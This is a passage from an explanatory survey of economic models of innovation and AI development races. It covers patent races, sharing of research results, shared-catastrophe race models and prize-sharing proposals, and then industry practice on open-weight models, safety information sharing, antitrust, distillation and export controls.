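| Value of each firm's place at the start | 18.0 million | 19.1 million |

The first stage takes about three times as long, but each firm is slightly better off because it spends so much less.

Effort falls for two reasons. One is that finishing first no longer gives a firm a lead, so neither firm has to hurry to avoid falling behind. If that were the only change, the firms would work at a pace of 0.202, as they would choose to in a joint venture, and each place would be worth 20.3 million.

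The rest of the fall in effort, from 0.202 to 0.113, comes from *free-riding*, or relying on someone else to pay for a benefit that everyone receives. A first-stage success is worth 11.3 million to each firm, or 22.6 million to the pair, but the firm doing the work pays the whole cost and counts only its own 11.3 million. This second fall leaves each firm about 1.2 million worse off than under the joint venture.

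Free sharing also reverses how the firms respond to each other. If one firm kept working at 0.352, the other would slow down to 0.063, because it would probably get the result from the first firm soon anyway. This follows from Grossman and Shapiro's condition that firms speed each other up only if a rival's success hurts them, which it no longer does.

*Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) makes a similar distinction in a model where researchers gradually lose confidence that a project will work. They do less research than a planner would want if losers still gain from a breakthrough, but they risk competing too much if a rival's breakthrough leaves them worse off.

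The slower race can be worse for everyone else. If the discovery is worth more than about 122 million to society, the ordinary race is better despite the extra spending, because the discovery comes two years sooner. Stafford and Trager raise the same concern about their own agreement, since they measure only what the two states gain, and a delay could hurt the rest of the world if the technology would have brought it large benefits.

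The firms could not sustain this arrangement by promising to share, because a firm that has just completed the first stage does better by keeping the result. Its position is then worth 53.1 million, compared with at most 36.5 million if it shares, even if the two firms then coordinate their final-stage speeds perfectly. The 53.1 million already allows for the rival continuing its own research after the promise is broken. Someone else, such as a funder or a government, would have to require the sharing.

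In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard always has something left to lose from a breakdown, because nobody knows how far away the milestone is. If each discovery has a 10 percent chance of reaching it, the leader can expect to make nine more ordinary discoveries first, at any point before the milestone. The laggard therefore expects another nine units if it keeps its promise, however many it has already received. An agreement that covered a known number of steps would be much weaker, because the laggard would have nothing to wait for after the last one.

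### Which features older models already had

Stafford and Trager say that no earlier model in any discipline combines four features: random progress, rivals who build up stocks of knowledge, strategic choices throughout, and accidents or other side effects that can harm all the rivals. Their model adds a fifth, the option to share part of one's results. The next table compares it with three earlier models.

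| | Grossman and Shapiro | Doraszelski | Erkal and Minehart | Stafford and Trager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random progress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stocks of knowledge | One completed stage | Yes | Completed steps | Yes |
| Choices throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accidents that harm all rivals | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sharing of partial results | Once | No | After every success | Every period |

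The first three features are common. Success was already random in Loury's 1979 model, and the firms in Reinganum's model accumulated knowledge and could adjust their effort throughout the race.

The models differ slightly in the first feature. Firms in the two licensing models know how many steps remain but not when they will finish, while Stafford and Trager's states know neither. In Doraszelski's race the discovery can also come at any moment, but his firms can't share their knowledge.

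The claim is wrong about sharing, because several patent race models allow it. In Grossman and Shapiro's 1985 model, the leader can license its intermediate result. In Erkal and Minehart's 2008 model, the firms decide whether to share after every success, and Fershtman and Markovich's 2009 model allows licences throughout a six-stage race. Erkal and Minehart's model has every feature on the list except accidents.

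Stafford and Trager may have missed this work. On patent races, they cite only Langinier and Moschini's *The Economics of Patents*, a 2002 overview of the patent system as a whole that predates Erkal and Minehart's paper. They cite neither of the two licensing models in the table.

Stafford and Trager acknowledge that payoffs during the race have a precedent too. They follow Budd, Harris and Vickers, whose 1993 model of an endless race also pays firms along the way. Combining such profits with a milestone still departs from the usual patent race model.

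The best-supported difference is that an accident can harm every rival. Recent models of AI races include such harm, so by 2026 the feature is no longer unusual. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of this harm from the effect of the prize by comparing an ordinary race with one in which laboratories still choose separately but can't improve their chance of the prize by working faster.

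### Whether paying a rival to stay out is new

Erkal and Minehart's model lets firms share after every success, but it doesn't cover Stafford and Trager's agreement, in which the laggard stops its own research and goes on receiving the leader's results. That can't happen in Erkal and Minehart's model because a firm that stops research before finishing is out of the game for good. Sharing in the newer model rewards the laggard for staying out of the race, whereas a licence in the older one keeps the laggard in the race or helps it progress.

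Economists had considered sharing for this purpose, but mostly outside multistage races. Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, identified two reasons to license a production technology: to replace an inefficient method of production and to avoid inefficient spending on research. According to Arora and Fosfuri (1998), in *Licensing in the Presence of Competing Technologies*, Nancy Gallini had shown in 1984 that a firm may also license strategically to deter entry. Stafford and Trager describe their agreement in nearly the same words, as deterring entry through sharing.

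Earlier work also examined punishment as a way to keep rivals sharing. *Technology-Trading Coalitions in Supergames* (Eaton and Eswaran, 1997) studied firms that trade technical information over a long period. (A supergame is a game that the same players repeat.) It found that the firms can sustain this trade by expelling any member that cheats while the others go on trading, and that this works better than dissolving the whole group.

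With only two rivals, the two punishments are the same, because expelling one leaves the other with nobody to trade with. An AI agreement among several states might therefore be easier to enforce than one in the two-state model. The states that kept their promises could go on sharing with each other, so they would lose less by punishing a cheat, and their threat to do so would be easier to believe.

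But having several leaders could also weaken the punishment. Arora and Fosfuri point out that when two firms hold competing technologies, a firm that sells a licence bears only part of the resulting loss of profit, and the other firm bears the rest. Both may then sell licences even if they would earn more in total if both refused. They mention Union Carbide, Himont and Mobil, which competed to sell licences for making polypropylene. If a laggard could get similar knowledge from a second leader, the first leader could not punish it by refusing to share.

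In other models, the threat is to spread knowledge. The leader in Spiegel's model can charge more for a licence by threatening to help another rival. *Intellectual Property Disclosure as ‘Threat’* (Baker, Lee and Mezzetti, 2008) also considers threats to disclose knowledge through licensing. The leader in Stafford and Trager's model instead threatens to stop sharing, which works only while it has something the laggard still wants.

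More recent work on contests also allows sharing, but not necessarily in every period. Lee and Jindapon (2024) model a research competition in which one firm can license its advanced technology to competitors. The firms can form a licensing coalition and bargain over the fees before the contest begins. A coalition always forms, and its size depends on the firms' bargaining power and the importance of the technology. This adds to the evidence that firms competing for a prize may still share, but we can infer little from it about whether they would keep sharing without a contract.

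### Which patent race conclusions still hold

Rivals can still provoke each other to work faster after sharing early results. Grossman and Shapiro's condition for this depends only on whether a rival's next success would hurt a firm, not on whether the firms have shared earlier results. In the two-stage race, both firms work at 0.696 once they reach the final stage together, whether the second firm got there through its own research, by licensing the result or by receiving it for free.

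Stafford and Trager's model can't show this pressure building gradually, because a state either does research or doesn't. The leader works at the same pace whether or not the laggard is racing. If states could adjust their effort, a leader whose rival stayed out would probably slow down, as the single firm does in the memoryless race. The agreement might then delay both the milestone and the ordinary discoveries the laggard is waiting for by more than the model implies.

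Once rivals can share in every period, effort and luck alone no longer decide who wins. In the two-stage race, a leader that gives away its result cuts its chance of winning from 83 percent to 50 percent before either firm does any more work. In Stafford and Trager's agreement, the laggard gives up its chance of winning altogether.

Some of the other differences have nothing to do with sharing. In many patent race models, for example, a laggard quits once it is far enough behind. In Stafford and Trager's model, it may continue at any distance if ordinary discoveries pay for its research. A patent race model could therefore be misleading about AI because it leaves out commercial income, even when laboratories share nothing.

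### Why Markov perfect equilibrium leaves out these agreements

Erkal and Minehart look only for Markov perfect equilibria. Their firms can still share without keeping track of each other's past behavior, because the laggard pays for each step on receipt and a court can enforce the deal.

Stafford and Trager's agreement does depend on the leader remembering whether the laggard kept its promise. Suppose a laggard two units behind breaks its promise and does research for one period, but neither side discovers anything. Both states begin the next period with the same knowledge as before. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, the leader has to treat the laggard as if it had kept its promise. The laggard can therefore try again, and race openly if it succeeds.

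The earlier calculation for secret research suggests that it would do so, since the laggard there would probably cheat even at the risk of an accident exposing it. Without any punishment for failed attempts, cheating is more attractive still. (A leader that refuses to share does leave a trace, because the gap grows. But a Markov strategy must respond to the larger gap in the same way if it arose by luck.)

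Memory can also make rivals work harder, as it can for the two firms with a free first-stage result. In the only Markov perfect equilibrium, each works at a pace of 0.113. If they can see each other's pace, they could instead agree to work at the joint venture's pace of 0.202, each threatening to drop back to 0.113 if the other slacks. A firm then gains from slacking only if the other takes more than about 20 months to notice. The punishment here is to do less research, whereas in Stafford and Trager's model it is to start a race.

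Rivals may fail to cooperate even when they can remember past behavior. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021) studies innovation that benefits a whole group, and looks for equilibria in which all members behave alike after any history. The only such equilibrium in its model is the Markov perfect equilibrium, so free-riding remains. In some other games, where members observe the group's total contribution perfectly, equilibria of this kind can overcome free-riding. The paper also describes earlier results in which cooperation breaks down when constant random noise hides members' contributions.

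These results don't apply directly to Stafford and Trager's agreement, because the leader and laggard in it have different duties and would not behave alike. The findings about noise are still relevant to real laboratories, which usually have to guess at a rival's effort from its hiring, purchases and releases.

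## AI race models in which speed endangers everyone

Shared harm, such as an accident that hurts every rival, gives each AI developer a reason to slow down. But a developer that slows down alone still faces the danger its rivals create.

In these models, "sharing" can mean three things. Developers can share results, which helps a rival reproduce them. They can share information about their progress, which shows a rival how far they have got without helping it catch up. And they can share the prize, so that the loser receives part of what the winner earns.

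### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started this line of models in 2016 with *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster. They found that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

An invented example with a similar set-up shows why. Two teams each have a capability between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works without a disaster. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher performance wins. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, while losing and a disaster are both worth 0.

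| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | The gap between the teams, up to 1 | 42% |

When both teams know both capabilities, the laggard takes no safety precautions, because it has nothing to lose. The leader must then keep its performance above the laggard's capability, so its safety level can be no higher than the gap between their capabilities. In a quarter of races, the gap is at least 1, and the leader can take every precaution. In the rest, the chance of disaster averages 56 percent.

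*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. It drops the assumption that the better performer always wins, so the weaker one sometimes wins by luck. Each extra unit of performance multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^m, where m is the *decisiveness* of the race.

With the payoffs above, two states with equal capabilities each choose a safety level of 2/m, up to a maximum of 1. Their chance of disaster is 80 percent when m is 10 and 50 percent when m is 4. If m is 4 and one state is a full unit ahead, the leader takes every precaution and wins 78 percent of the time. The chance of disaster falls to 15 percent, and disaster happens only when the laggard wins.

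Revealing capabilities can therefore calm two states if they turn out to be far apart, but alarm them if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is larger on average unless the race is highly decisive. Better information might have helped in the race to build the first nuclear bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged the United States to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

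In this model, states choose their safety level only once. A state can learn where its rival stands in the race, but it cannot see the rival slow down and then slow down in response. The model is therefore weak evidence against monitoring a slowdown both sides have agreed to.

### When a laggard catches up

Sharing results with a laggard narrows the gap itself. In the example above, a narrower gap always makes the race more dangerous, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) found that it can also make the race safer.

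In their model, two states gain technical knowledge at random. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. A state that deploys can choose a more powerful version that it understands less well. A disaster harms both states. *Enmity* measures how much each state minds the other winning.

If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is very far behind, the laggard doesn't deploy a risky version until it catches up, so catching up raises the shared risk. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close, it may deploy a risky version because it can't win any other way. Catching up then lowers the risk by giving it a safer way to win. Whether sharing results with a rival is safe may therefore depend on how hostile the two sides are. Stafford and Trager's sharing agreement keeps the gap constant, so it wouldn't remove a laggard's existing incentive to deploy a risky version.

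Sharing safety research can also increase the total risk, because a state that would have waited may decide to deploy a version of the technology that has become somewhat safer. Stafford and colleagues find that further safety improvements always reduce the total risk once the technology is safe enough, and that this point comes sooner when enmity is high. The result depends on states being able to judge the risk of each version, which may be difficult for a technology that nobody has used.

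### Racing at an expected loss

One might expect a sufficiently terrible disaster to stop a race. The two-firm memoryless race shows why it may not. Suppose the discovery brings each firm an expected harm of H million dollars, whoever makes it. The winner then gets 100 − H and the loser gets −H, so winning is still worth 100 million more than losing. With the same costs and discount rate as before, each firm's speed solves

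150p² − 90p − 10 + 0.1H = 0

The harm hardly matters to a firm's decision because holding back only delays it, and a rival may cause it anyway. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Expected harm to each firm | Speed when racing | Speed when coordinated | Value of the race to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.696 | 0.270 | 30.4 |
| 30 | 0.670 | 0.156 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 0.642 | 0 | −24.2 |

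If the discovery would cause each firm 60 million in harm, their combined loss would exceed the value of the prize, so a coordinated pair would do no research. Racing firms slow down by only 8 percent, and each expects to lose 24.2 million. A firm that quit would expect to lose 40 million, because the other would continue alone. If both stopped, either could gain 20 million by starting again alone.

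Adding firms can also make a profitable race unprofitable. At a harm of 30 million each, a firm alone expects to gain 41.3 million, and two racing firms expect to gain 3.0 million each. With three firms, each expects to lose 9.5 million, but the third still joins because it would lose 27.9 million if it stayed out while the other two raced.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find a threshold in the number of firms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Below the threshold, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, but above it, firms race even though they expect the value of achieving it to be negative. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would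 hit firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of developers. According to UChicago Harris, more resources can improve safety when there are few developers, because they can then spend more on both safety and speed. A cap on computing power could therefore make a market with few developers more dangerous.

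The weakest assumption is probably that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, so that each firm gets less when there are more firms. A new AI company often brings its own investors and chips. The firms also choose only once, like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, reaches a stronger conclusion. Two players can each deploy AGI first, at a cost of I. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises the longer they wait, and it is then worth A. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. With S as the follower's share of the prize, the payoffs are

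Leader: (1 − S)πA − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπA − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. It therefore cancels when a player compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first, and the player prefers to lead whenever

A > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose deployment costs 10, a disaster costs each player 200, AGI is safe 80 percent of the time and the winner takes everything. A player would rather deploy first than let the rival do so if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff for that player only above 62.5, and for both players combined only above 112.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 62.5 the "suicide region". If a disaster costs 400 instead, the region extends to 112.5, but players are just as willing to deploy.

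This gets worse when a player believes it is the safer developer. In the example, suppose a player thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. By its estimate, deploying first reduces expected disaster losses by 20, twice the cost of deployment. It would therefore rather deploy than let the rival do so, even if AGI were worth nothing.

These results assume that if a player holds back, the rival will deploy at that same moment. If both could wait while safety improved, the loss from disaster would no longer cancel out. Tan acknowledges a 2025 finding by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that mutual restraint can be stable when the loss from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that they study a choice made before the race begins, whereas his players are already racing. The cancellation describes the last days of a race well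 if no one expects it to stop, but it doesn't show that the race couldn't have been stopped earlier.

### Sharing the prize between developers

Giving the loser part of the prize also slows a race in which the harm is shared. In Tan's example, a player prefers to lead once the prize is worth more than 12.5. Promising the follower 44 percent of the prize raises that threshold to 112.5, the same as if the player counted both players' losses. If the players split the prize equally, neither gains by leading, because the leader alone pays for deployment.

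The two-firm race gives a similar result. At an expected harm of 60 million each, the research speed is 0.642 when the winner takes the whole prize. An 80 to 20 split reduces this to 0.369, and a 55 to 45 split stops the research altogether. In the earlier case without harm, even an equal split left both firms doing some research. Shared harm and prize sharing slow research more together than either does alone, since the harm discourages a firm only once it has less to gain from winning.

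Tan suggests a "windfall clause", under which the winner would hand over part of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this arrangement in 2020. Tan argues that promising too much is safer than promising too little, because delay does less harm than a catastrophe.

A windfall clause would be hard to enforce against the winner. Tan assumes that AGI would give its owner military, political and economic dominance, and a winner that powerful could refuse to pay. The clause is more credible if the prize is ordinary profits that courts can reach, but then the race isn't as close to winner-takes-all as his model assumes.

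Tan's other proposal is to make a developer deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. To offset both players' losses, the deposit would have to be twice what each would lose in a disaster. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit enough to offset global ruin, so he recommends smaller deposits as a partial deterrent.

### How far three laboratories would slow down

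In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much racing might shorten the *takeoff period*, the time between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to research on more capable AI. A laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain.

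A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard of catastrophe by enough. For N laboratories under a common rule, which sets one research share for all of them, that minimum reduction is the monthly discount rate, r. For a racing laboratory it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning and π is now the prize's share of what the laboratories have at stake. The first term is N times larger than under the common rule because each laboratory counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. The second term comes from the contest for the prize. With three laboratories, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, a racing laboratory needs a reduction of about 8.3 percent before it will accept a month's delay, 33 times as much as under a common rule.

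| | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Choosing separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is mostly an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The 69 months is calculated from those choices. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the best common rule uses 0.72 percent of computing power, for which Gan's formula gives a takeoff period of about 48 months. If that chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes laboratories race at the assumed pace.

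The gain from slowing down also depends on safety knowledge growing over time. In the main version, half of the usual safety learning continues even without any computing power. If laboratories learned nothing during a delay, they would not slow down while racing, and a common rule would not slow them either, because a longer takeoff would only prolong the danger. The assumption that safety knowledge grows with time is probably the model's weakest. It may hold if safety research mostly needs careful thought, but not if researchers can learn how to control an advanced system only after someone has built it.

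Gan's results give little support for relying on one laboratory's restraint. If one cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two go from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent. UChicago Harris reports more hopefully that competitors should also slow down if a laboratory makes a believable commitment to caution. In Gan's model, rivals match a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is large enough compared with what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, and otherwise they speed up.

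Safety rules that don't limit speed also help less than expected. Raising every laboratory's safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, while research rises from 50 to 75 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

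### When every laboratory publishes at once

Gan finds that laboratories would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each published every capability finding immediately, because they would all work from the same knowledge and finish at the same time.

When laboratories share all their findings, one that does extra research can't improve its odds of winning, because its rivals advance just as far. By speeding up everyone's progress, it also raises the hazard at every laboratory. If one of three laboratories adds a unit of research, the shared finish date moves closer and the shared hazard rises, each by a third as much as if all three had added one. Because both effects shrink in the same proportion, each laboratory faces the same trade-off between the hazard and the benefit of finishing sooner as it would under a common rule.

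Removing only the contest wouldn't be enough. If the prize went to a random laboratory but each laboratory kept its findings to itself, each would still ignore two thirds of the hazard it created. Research would stay at 0.33 percent of computing power instead of falling to 0.06 percent.

The condition is demanding because every laboratory has to publish all its findings promptly. If they publish six months late, a laboratory that gets six months ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 44 percent chance of winning, up from 33 percent. Any findings they keep private give them another reason to race, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish. A laboratory would also gain by breaking the publication rule, so something outside the model has to make all of them comply. Revealing how much computing power goes to safety wouldn't have the same effect as publishing, because it shares no findings.

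In the two-stage patent race, free-riding made firms that shared freely even slower than a joint venture. Gan's laboratories don't free-ride because research costs them nothing in the model, which leaves out the income they could earn by using the same computing power for customers. If the model included that income, open publication would probably make them slower than the common rule would. That might be safer, but it would also delay the benefits.

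### When rivals notice too late

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above a safety threshold, which rises steadily. *Pacing* means that both firms stay exactly at the threshold as it rises.

A hypothetical case illustrates the effect of a delay in noticing. Suppose a firm's profits grow by 40 percent a year when it races and shrink by 20 percent a year when its rival races, and firms discount the future at 30 percent a year. The threshold rises at half of full speed, and the hazard of disaster is the same no matter how far the leading firm is above the threshold.

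| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | 6 months |
| 0.15 | 3.1 years |
| 0.18 | 7.1 years |
| 0.20 or more | Any delay |

At a hazard of 0.15, pacing is worth five times a firm's current yearly profit. Breaking away is worth only four times that profit if the rival responds immediately, but 5.2 times if the rival takes four years to notice, because the firm has built up a lead by then.

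The delay matters only when the danger is intermediate. If the danger is low, both firms earn more by racing together, so even perfect monitoring can't sustain pacing. If it is high enough, a firm prefers to stay at the threshold even when it could speed up unseen. Greater danger deters nobody in Tan's model because the players can't avoid the disaster by waiting. In the pacing model, a frontier firm that slows down reduces the danger for a while, even if its rival keeps racing to catch up.

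If firms can monitor each other immediately, pacing can also be a Markov perfect equilibrium, unlike the two laboratories' agreement to go slowly. A firm that speeds up gains a visible lead, so its rival can respond to the current state of the race without remembering who broke the agreement.

The weakest assumption is that safety improves at a known, fixed rate whatever the firms do. Real developers can neglect safety research as well as speed up, and nobody knows exactly how much capability is safe. If two firms disagreed about the threshold, the more optimistic one could appear to be cheating while believing it was keeping to the safe pace.

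An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that cannot resume development once they stop. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop. The danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so once both have stopped, they can keep using what they have built without further risk.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how long they race. In an example where two firms divide a fixed market, each extra year of progress multiplies a firm's odds of winning a customer by about 1.5, and the yearly hazard of disaster rises by 0.05 with each year of development, the firms stop after between 2.3 and 4 years. At four years, a firm would prefer to stop once its rival had, so either can stop knowing that the other will follow. The chance that disaster has already struck is 12 percent at 2.3 years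 and 33 percent at four. Two firms that stay level each have half the market whenever they stop, so racing longer adds danger without increasing either firm's share.

If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may never stop, and disaster becomes certain. If they learn quickly enough, they will eventually stop, but each firm would still prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has.

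Better monitoring can even do harm at first when a firm suspects that its rival might never stop. With moderate trust, both firms could stop immediately. Somewhat faster detection can prevent this because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof, but still faster detection restores the immediate stop. The result depends heavily on the assumption that stopping is permanent. A real laboratory that paused could restart within days, so its rival would need to keep checking long after the first announcement.

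## What AI developers share, and what leaks

In the agreement Stafford and Trager model, the leader hands over one unit of knowledge at a time, and the laggard has no other source. AI companies in late 2026 have no such arrangement. They make some of their work public and exchange warnings in confidence, and a good deal of their knowledge also leaks to rivals without their consent.

### Open and closed models

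*Open-weight models* are the most valuable thing companies give away. Their parameters, the numbers set during training, are public, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Customers can use a *closed* model only through an interface that its developer controls. The strongest open models come mostly from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), although OpenAI and Google have released open models too.

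A company that downloads an open model gets its abilities at once, but not necessarily the training data or the experience of building it. This makes the release less useful to a rival that wants to build a better model.

Companies also change their minds about openness. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes several reversals. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta has since moved towards closed ones. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek released its R1 model openly. These changes may be partly explained by the earlier finding that companies publish more in fields where they lag, since a follower loses less by giving its work away.

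It is harder to establish whether laboratories now publish less about their methods. Epoch AI notes that closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its table of models gives estimates of training compute for GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. The missing estimates are weak evidence of growing secrecy, because some recent open models have no estimate either.

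### Warnings exchanged in confidence

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They signed an agreement to do so in March 2025, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers model weaknesses such as *jailbreaks* (ways around a model's safeguards), threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

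The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what members may do with shared information. Every permitted use concerns safety or security, such as improving safety tests or detecting attacks. Formally, a member can't use a rival's warning to build a more capable product.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum gave no figures and was assessing its own programme.

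Confidentiality matters here because a public warning can help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The information that Forum members exchange does little to help a laggard reach a milestone. News of a dangerous capability helps most, because rivals learn from it that the capability is possible. Members don't promise restraint in return, so the arrangement is more like a joint defence than the bargain in Stafford and Trager's model.

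### What competition law allows

American competition law seems to allow some exchange of this kind. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice said that well-designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends that statement as a model for AI, but warns that it may not cover coordination on capabilities, release dates or the pace of development.

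An agreement to slow down would depend on those subjects. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that such an agreement could count as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Plaintiffs have already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating a slowdown, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

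The companies have asked for relief from antitrust law, but accounts differ on how much they want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a request by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a narrow waiver covering safety measures. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that companies wanted a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

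FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the largest companies from competition. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether existing law was clear enough.

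In the two-firm patent race, a ban on agreements to slow down can benefit society, but if the shared harm is large enough, the ban keeps both firms in a race that leaves them worse off. Stafford and Trager's agreement would face an even greater legal obstacle between two companies, because a court might see it as paying a competitor to stay out of the market. Governments bargaining with each other would not face that obstacle.

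### What rivals learn anyway

A company can train its own model on the outputs of a rival's, a practice usually called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

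Distillation works less well as the receiving model gets smaller. On a mathematics competition test, R1 scored 80 percent, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 73 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. The receiving company still has to do much of its own training by trial and error to get strong reasoning. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

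Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's analysis, reaches a similar view. It says Chinese laboratories do strong research of their own and argues that distillation mainly speeds up the last step from a good model to one near the frontier.

American companies may now be cooperating to prevent distillation. A business commentary titled *Frontier Model Forum* relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are using the Forum to share ways to detect it. If that is right, the leaders are using a channel for sharing knowledge partly to keep other knowledge from a laggard.

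Rivals can also learn from the fact that something works. After OpenAI released o1, the first *reasoning model* (a model trained to work through a problem before answering), several laboratories released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Laboratories seem to learn at least where to look when they see a rival succeed, unlike the firms in Grossman and Shapiro's race.

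Staff who change employers also carry knowledge with them, to both leaders and laggards. Researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, while others leave universities and smaller laboratories for the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Higher pay probably helps the leaders learn from laggards by hiring their staff.

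Theft is the hardest leak to measure, because thieves have no reason to announce it and victims may never find out. The Forum's members consider unauthorised access to their models a threat worth warning each other about, but that doesn't show how much anyone has stolen.

### What export controls hold back

American export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power than MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The controls explain only part of this gap, since Chinese companies are also behind in making their own chips and American companies are building enormous data centres.

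The controls restrict access to chips, an input to research, but don't stop research results from spreading. A laggard may read about a new method on the day it appears but lack the chips to test it. According to Epoch AI, most of a laboratory's computing power goes to experiments, so a shortage of chips slows the search for new ideas as well as the training of finished models.

Companies can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting computing power through the cloud. Even so, Epoch AI thinks the gap in capabilities is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said it may be widening. In the longer term, the outcome depends on policy and on how fast China improves its own chips.

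### How far behind the followers are

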